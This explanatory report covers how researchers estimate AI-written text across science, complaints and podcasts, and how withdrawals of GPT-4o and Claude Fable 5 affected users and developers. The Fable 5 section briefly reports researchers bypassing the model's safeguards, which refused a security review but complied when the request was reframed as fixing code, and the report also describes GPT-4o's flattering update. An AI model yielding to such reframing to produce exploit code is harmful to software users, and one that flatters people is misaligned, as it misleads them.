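Detectors built to judge single documents also struggle with edited text. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that a leading detector's scores barely changed after a model revised scientific abstracts. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 medical articles, or 2.7 per cent. Fifteen of the 7,251 articles acknowledged AI help with the writing, but the detector rated only six of those as more than 10 per cent AI-generated. Some of the other nine may have used AI only for grammar.

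A detector that is unreliable for one document can still help estimate the share of AI text in a large sample if its error rates are known. For example, if it catches 90 per cent of AI pages, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, and flags 25 per cent of the sample, the true share is (25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 24 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a more elaborate correction of this kind and estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Without the correction, the same detector flagged a good deal of text as AI on pages that predate ChatGPT.

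### Complaints, press releases and job adverts

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture estimate to text from outside science. They analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304 million job adverts on LinkedIn and 15,919 United Nations press releases. The table compares their results with those for peer reviews at two AI conferences. The figures from before ChatGPT are false positives, so they show how much of each estimate could be error.

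| Texts | Before ChatGPT | Latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews for the ICLR conference | 1.6% | 10.6% (2024) |
| Reviews for the EMNLP conference | Not available | 16.9% (2023) |
| US consumer complaints | 1.5% | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2 to 3% | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Job adverts by small firms | 0 to 2% | 5 to 10% (October 2023) |
| United Nations press releases | Not given | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

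Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant rise. In the complaints, the increase began three to four months after ChatGPT's release, and the share had reached 15.3 per cent by August 2023.

The method can also show which groups have taken up AI. AI text reached 10 to 15 per cent in some kinds of job advert from small firms founded after 2015, but mostly stayed below 5 per cent for small firms founded before 1980. Complaints from areas with fewer graduates had slightly more AI text than those from areas with more, the reverse of the usual pattern with new technology. Results for small groups are less reliable. The share of AI text in complaints was 29 per cent in Arkansas and 3 per cent in West Virginia, but 17 per cent in both California and New York, which had far more complaints, so some of the variation between states is probably noise.

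Growth slowed in all these collections from late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people who wanted to use AI may already have been using it, or that newer models may have become harder to tell from human writers. The biomedical results favour the second explanation, since the estimate for abstracts rose from 31 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent in 2025. But scientists may have behaved differently from people complaining about a bank.

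### Newer models have other habits

The mixture estimate depends on how researchers produce the AI sample. Holzwarth and colleagues report that two teams made such estimates for abstracts of computer science papers from early 2024, and got 35 and 18 per cent.

In the one-word example, suppose the researchers' model uses the word in 11 per cent of sentences, but authors have moved to a newer model that uses it in 6 per cent. If AI wrote a tenth of the text, the word would appear in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 per cent of sentences. The estimator, still assuming 11 per cent for AI text, would put the AI share at 5 per cent, half the true figure.

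*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers preprints up to June 2024, used GPT-3.5 for its AI sample. That was reasonable for 2023, when most people used that model, but it becomes a worse choice with each new release. Liang and colleagues advise choosing the model that authors were most likely using at the time, but only the providers know which model that was.

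The excess vocabulary method needs no sample of AI text, so researchers don't have to guess which model or prompt writers used. It can still go out of date if researchers keep using an old word list. Holzwarth and colleagues used style words from 2024 to analyze papers from 2025, after checking that almost all of the words still appeared in abstracts more often than in 2022.

### Writers avoid the words that researchers publish

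In March and April 2024, several research teams published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta tracked those words in about 1.3 million abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before journals publish them. "Delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often in April 2024, while "significant", which was less widely known as a sign of ChatGPT, kept becoming more common. Some authors were evidently still using chatbots but removing the best-known signs of it.

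Geng and Trotta argue that GPT-4o did not cause the fall, as others had suggested, because the fall began in April and GPT-4o came out in May. Later models may well have continued the decline, since GPT-5 uses "delve" much less than the early GPT models did.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found the same split in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Some of their 80 terms declined from 2024 to 2025 while others kept rising. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, concludes that a list validated for one year soon becomes outdated.

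Avoidance makes the simple gap smaller, but the gap is still a valid lower bound. Avoidance is a bigger problem for estimates meant to be close to the true value. One way around it is to track features that writers don't think to remove. Geng and Trotta recommend very common words, including those that chatbots use less than people do, and show that "is" and "are" have been declining steadily in abstracts. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tracks antithesis, which sets one idea against its opposite, in papers on language technology. But authors can start to avoid a habit like that too once a paper has pointed it out.

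### People who pick up the words themselves

Use of "delve" could also rise because people who have read a lot of chatbot text begin to write that way unaided. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from direct use of chatbots, though they expect the effect to be much smaller and slower.

Unscripted speech offers a way to study whether people pick up chatbots' vocabulary, since they can't paste a chatbot's words into it. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may have helped write.

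Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied podcasts, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They trained software to recognise unscripted speech and kept 824,634 episodes. To estimate how each word's use would have changed without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control for it, a weighted mix of other words that chatbots don't favour and whose use had followed the same path until ChatGPT's release.

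In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts and did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. The effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

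They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes later, when people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether the habit persists.

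People do pick up the words, but the podcast figures suggest that this explains little of the change in scientific writing. "Delve" rose by less than 50% in speech, while "delves" became 28 times as common as expected in abstracts. The comparison is rough because podcast guests and biomedical authors are different people. It is also less reassuring for common words, because a rise of a few points in people's own use can move the corrected bound by ten points.

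### Light editing and full drafting

The excess-vocabulary method counts an abstract the same way whether a chatbot smoothed two sentences or wrote all of it, as long as the text contains one word from the list. Kobak and colleagues therefore refer to abstracts "processed" by AI. The 89 per cent for full papers likewise includes papers in which AI may have rewritten only one paragraph.

The mixture estimate is somewhat better at separating AI proofreading from AI writing. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of old reviews, the estimate hardly rose. When they had it expand a reviewer's bullet points into full paragraphs, the method counted the result as AI text. An expert who made every judgement in a review and had ChatGPT write it up could therefore add as much to the estimated AI share as a reviewer who never read the paper.

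The two methods also differ in that Kobak's figures are shares of documents, while the mixture estimates are shares of text. If AI wrote one sentence in ten of every review, it would account for 10 per cent of the text but would have been used in 100 per cent of the reviews.

### How late the estimates arrive

Outside researchers must wait for people to adopt a model and publish their texts, then collect and analyse those texts before they can estimate AI use. The table covers only the time taken by collection and analysis.

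| Texts | Latest texts analysed | Estimate made public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | August 2026 | October 2026 | 2 months |
| US consumer complaints | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 months |
| PubMed abstracts | December 2024 | July 2025 | 7 months |
| Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months |
| Job adverts by small firms | October 2023 | February 2025 | 16 months |

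Journals add a delay before that, because a paper can spend months in review after its authors finish writing. Patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months, so Liang and colleagues could say little about patents.

Preliminary figures are available sooner but tend to be low. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) gave a lower bound on AI use of 10 per cent, based on abstracts up to June 2024. The bound rose to 13.5 per cent when the full year's abstracts were included.

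Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI could have found that its model overused words such as "delve". Yakura and colleagues measured this overuse by having models polish texts written before ChatGPT and comparing the words before and after, and OpenAI could have run the same test. Outsiders published their lists of marker words about 16 months after the launch. Testing one copy of a model is enough to show that it overuses "delve", but it would not have shown podcast hosts beginning to say the word.

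The change in speech has partly reversed. By early 2026, use of "delve" had fallen to 15 per cent below its control in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues attribute this to speakers avoiding a word they now associated with AI, and to OpenAI's newer models using it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed above their controls.

### Sameness, harm and blame

Corpus methods are best at measuring the spread of AI use, and they also provide some evidence that writing is becoming more uniform. In 2022, 92 per cent of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of Holzwarth's marker words, compared with 79 per cent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96 and 95 per cent. Part of that convergence is an artefact, because two shares close to 100 per cent can't differ much.

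For each conference paper, Liang and colleagues identified the review most similar to the others and the review least similar to them. The estimated AI share was higher among the most similar reviews. If a paper's reviewers all rely on one model, its authors may get the same opinion several times and mistake it for agreement among independent experts. The researchers stress that the link between AI use and similarity is a correlation. Reviewers with little to say may both write generic reviews and turn to ChatGPT.

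Measuring this sameness does not establish whether it does damage. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) uses a classifier to separate AI-assisted papers from the rest in a set of 69,209 health informatics articles. The AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics and meanings, but they drew on more diverse references and had similar visibility and impact. As in the petrol study, classification mistakes would make the difference look smaller than it is. Citations are also a poor measure of harm, since papers in a field that narrows as a whole could keep citing each other at the same rate.

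The causes are easier to establish for speech than for writing. The timing of the change and the random assignment in Yakura's experiment both suggest that chatbots caused it. But the researchers can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the ordinary words they used as controls.

Tracing changes in published text to a particular provider is harder still. Kobak and colleagues can't tell one model's influence from another's. Yakura and colleagues based their main analysis on the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when GPT-3.5 dominated the market, because people now use models from many companies. A mixture estimate could in principle include a separate AI sample for each provider, but models that write similarly would be almost impossible to tell apart, and an author may use several of them on one paper.

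## Withdrawing a model that people and firms depend on

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people did with it or the habits they formed around it. That hardly mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in about 24 hours, because users had had it for only a few days. Two later withdrawals were harder. In August 2025 OpenAI removed a model that many people had used for more than a year, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off a three-day-old model.

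### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move important work, such as creative brainstorming, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

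OpenAI announced the second removal in advance, telling users on 29 January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The reason was low use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day.

That share is more significant than it sounds. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them would be 800,000 people. The true number was probably lower, since fewer people use ChatGPT daily than weekly. But the percentage is of all users, and Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could pick a model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those able to choose.

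*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what the removals meant to people. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and worries about AI. The model kept 575,000 posts and classed about 8,500 of them as grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, the two months in which OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Smaller peaks came after Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the next spring.

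One user thanked the model for six months of companionship and described grief that still made them cry. Another had never wanted an AI friend but missed the model's tone and thought users should be able to choose it.

The researchers counted posts, so they can't say how many people grieved, or for how long. More than half the posts came from three forums. When the researchers checked the language model's first search, only 70 per cent of the posts it had kept described harm from AI. But such errors would have to cluster in the same two months to produce those peaks. Posts also rose within days of each change.

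Protest on this scale is good evidence of dependence, but a provider needs more than that to decide whether to bring a model back. Part of GPT-4o's appeal was the eagerness to please that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. Users who valued the model complained when OpenAI withdrew it, while anyone it had been misleading had less reason to speak up, as in April.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, so firms that had built products on the model could still use it after 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some individual users were making their own replacements before that date.

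### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations had. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

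Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's advice to business customers, cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris's explanation that the model refused to review some code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it.

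Anthropic argued that the finding didn't justify a recall. In its own tests, every model could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, a little over 18 days after the order.

Withdrawing Fable 5 caused immediate but limited damage. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) describes sessions failing midway and new requests falling back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces adds that software calling Fable 5 by name through the API received errors. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, the head of an Indian security company complains that access vanished "inside ninety minutes". Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reports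 that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded since the launch.

Forrester judged that large firms had probably suffered little, because most were still testing the model. The launch notice from GitHub (2026), the code-hosting site, supports this. GitHub was gradually adding Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, and administrators at business customers had to switch it on. The British MP Alistair Carns, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but a three-day-old pilot is unlikely to have handled much of a hospital's work.

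### How programmers worked without it

The suspension was a natural experiment because users did not choose when they lost the model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The data came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone merges (accepts) or turns down. Claude Code can record in a pull request which model helped to write it.

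While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 per cent of these developers' Claude-assisted requests specified it. During the suspension that share fell to 0.9 per cent, and 74.6 per cent specified Opus 4.8. The developers' output didn't drop, as each opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

Hua compared how often each developer's requests were merged within seven days, with and without access to Fable 5, then subtracted the change over the same days among 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. After this adjustment, the share merged was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 4.3). Fable 5 had scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability.

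The merge rate is a crude measure, though. These developers were already getting 92.7 per cent of their requests merged within a week before the launch, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers had merged 95 per cent of their own. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality. Three days is also too short for developers to become dependent on a model, and they were mostly going back to one they could have been using the week before.

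Hua's comparison, like an ordinary A/B test, also can't detect crowding, because thousands of former Fable 5 users moving to Opus 4.8 would have slowed Opus 4.8 for both groups. A provider planning a withdrawal would need to know about that slowdown too.

When Fable 5 came back, the same developers named it in only 26.9 per cent of their requests over the next two weeks. It had become more awkward to use. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and were due to pay extra after 7 July. According to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), Anthropic moved that date to 12 July after complaints. Some developers may also have found Opus 4.8 good enough.

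### What a provider can put back

The served model is the easiest thing to restore, because the provider still has the files and runs the servers. Even so, GPT-4o came back only for paying users, and Fable 5 came back under the same name but behaved differently.

Prompts and software written around a model take time to adapt when it is withdrawn. A team may have spent months adjusting its prompts until the model reliably produced the format its other programs expect. Forrester warns that models behave so differently that switching between them requires changes to engineering and design. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers keep some older models for a limited period while they update their customised versions of ChatGPT or finish projects, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

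A small difference between models can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in a row. If its usual model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes about 90 per cent of tasks without an error. If the replacement gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, that falls to about 74 per cent. A person who checks each step, as many programmers do, would hardly notice the change, but an unattended workflow would fail almost three times as often.

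Withdrawing a model does not remove the work it has already helped produce. In every phase of Hua's study, the median pull request was merged in under half an hour, so code from a faulty model can be part of a project long before the provider knows about the fault. Finding that code later depends on labels. Claude Code adds the model's name to a project's history by default, but developers can remove it, and only about 1 per cent of merged requests named the model in their descriptions. The biomedical abstracts that chatbots helped to write will also stay in the record, and published prose usually carries no label.

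Skills can decline while a tool is doing part of the job, and withdrawing the tool exposes the decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations, and looked only at examinations done without the software. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent).

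The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study was observational and something else may have changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in the later period, including 734 done with the software, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. The study doesn't show whether detection recovers after doctors stop using the software. If the software did cause the decline, switching it off would leave patients worse off than if the clinics had never introduced it.

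Programmers may depend on AI in general more than on any one model. In a study by He and colleagues (July 2026), the output of 802 developers roughly doubled under a mandate to use AI. An employer that planned around the doubled output and then lost all access to AI would get only about half the output it had planned for, even if its developers' own skills were intact. Hua cites a more reassuring study of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, in which the overall output of experienced developers didn't change, but chatbots then did much less of a programmer's work than coding agents do now.

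Users' attachment to a model is also hard to reverse. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, which delayed the loss by six months for some users, and posts expressing grief peaked again in February 2026.

A provider can't recall open weights, such as GPT-2's, and open weights can also undermine the withdrawal of a different model. Anthropic reports that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese series whose earlier versions anyone can download, so the US order did little to keep the ability to find those vulnerabilities from foreigners.

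The same permanence is an advantage for users. Forrester advises firms to explore running models on their own machines so that nobody outside can switch them off. People attached to GPT-4o could have kept using it if they had been able to download a copy, but it would also have continued to flatter them.

### Notice, fixed versions and rehearsed fallbacks

Companies give very different amounts of warning before withdrawing a model. The Copilot dates below come from GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) and a later GitHub notice (2026).

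| Model and service | Announced | Withdrawn | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Fable 5, all services | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (fast) in GitHub Copilot | 18 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 days |
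| Six models in GitHub Copilot, including Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 32 days |

Fifteen days is enough to export some conversations, but it's short for a firm that has to rewrite and retest its prompts. GitHub suggests a replacement for each model it withdraws, so customers at least don't have to look for one. A notice period doesn't help when a government orders a withdrawal with immediate effect, and Forrester points out that the law may forbid a provider to warn its customers.

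Version pinning protects customers from surprises like the April 2025 update, but only until the provider retires the pinned version. A customer who calls a model by an exact name, such as the dated "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", keeps getting that version after newer ones come out. Anthropic retired this one on 15 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Pinning can also make a sudden withdrawal worse. When Fable 5 was suspended, people using Claude's apps moved to another model automatically, while software that called Fable 5 by name stopped working. A firm that pins a version therefore needs a fallback model in the same software.

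The research firm Forrester recommends that firms list every workflow that depends on a single model and test a backup model before they need it. Gartner, another research firm, advises firms to separate their most important work from any one model or provider. Firms can test the backup by sending it a small share of ordinary work each week and comparing the results, much as engineers do in a canary release. This would reveal, for example, a ten-step agent that fails three times as often on the backup.

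A drill by one firm can't test what happens when everyone needs the backup at once. Suppose two models of equal size each run at 60 per cent of capacity. If one is withdrawn and all its users move to the other, demand reaches 120 per cent of the remaining model's capacity. Every firm's drill would have succeeded, because each moved only a small share of the traffic. Only the providers could rehearse the full switch, and when the two models belong to different companies, neither company knows how many of the other's customers would arrive.

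Rowe and colleagues discuss proposals that AI companion services give users advance notice, shut down gradually and provide a readable copy of their conversations. They think these measures would meet the needs that grieving users most often express. GitHub did something similar for a few programmers when it let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 after other customers lost it.

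A provider could also withdraw a model in stages, just as it can release one in stages. If OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o for 1 per cent of its users in the summer of 2025, it would probably have learned how attached people were before it removed the model for everyone. A small test can detect attachment because each person's loss doesn't depend on how many others lose the model. However, online protest would spread beyond the test group, and people would worry about a removal that might never reach them.

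Retiring a model slowly is the wrong choice when the model is doing harm. Keeping the April update in service for three more months would have continued to expose everyone who used ChatGPT to its flattery. A provider therefore needs to be able to withdraw a faulty model quickly and retire a sound one slowly. It sometimes has to decide which kind a model is, and GPT-4o was arguably both. The decision gets harder the longer a faulty version stays in service, because more people and software come to rely on it.

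### Is it easy to switch?

Anyone who thinks these worries are exaggerated can point to Hua's developers, who changed models within a day and kept working at the same rate. Many firms already use several models, too. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* relays a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81 per cent of large companies ran three or more families of models in 2026. (DesignRush gives the change since the year before in two incompatible ways, so the trend is unclear.)

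Hua's result is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that losing the newest model does programmers little harm when the previous one remains. But these developers moved from one Anthropic model to another, often inside the same tool and with the same instructions, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to change provider. The a16z figure doesn't show this either, since a company may use one model for programming, another for customer service and a third for images without any of them being ready to replace another.

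Switching also offers little to people who miss a particular companion. To them, another model is the problem, however capable it is.

A second provider helps only if it stays available. Forrester argues that moving to a European or Chinese model just exchanges one government's control for another's. An American alternative may be no safer. Anthropic says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 could both identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If the government had suspended every model with that ability, customers would have lost access to both at the same time as Fable 5.
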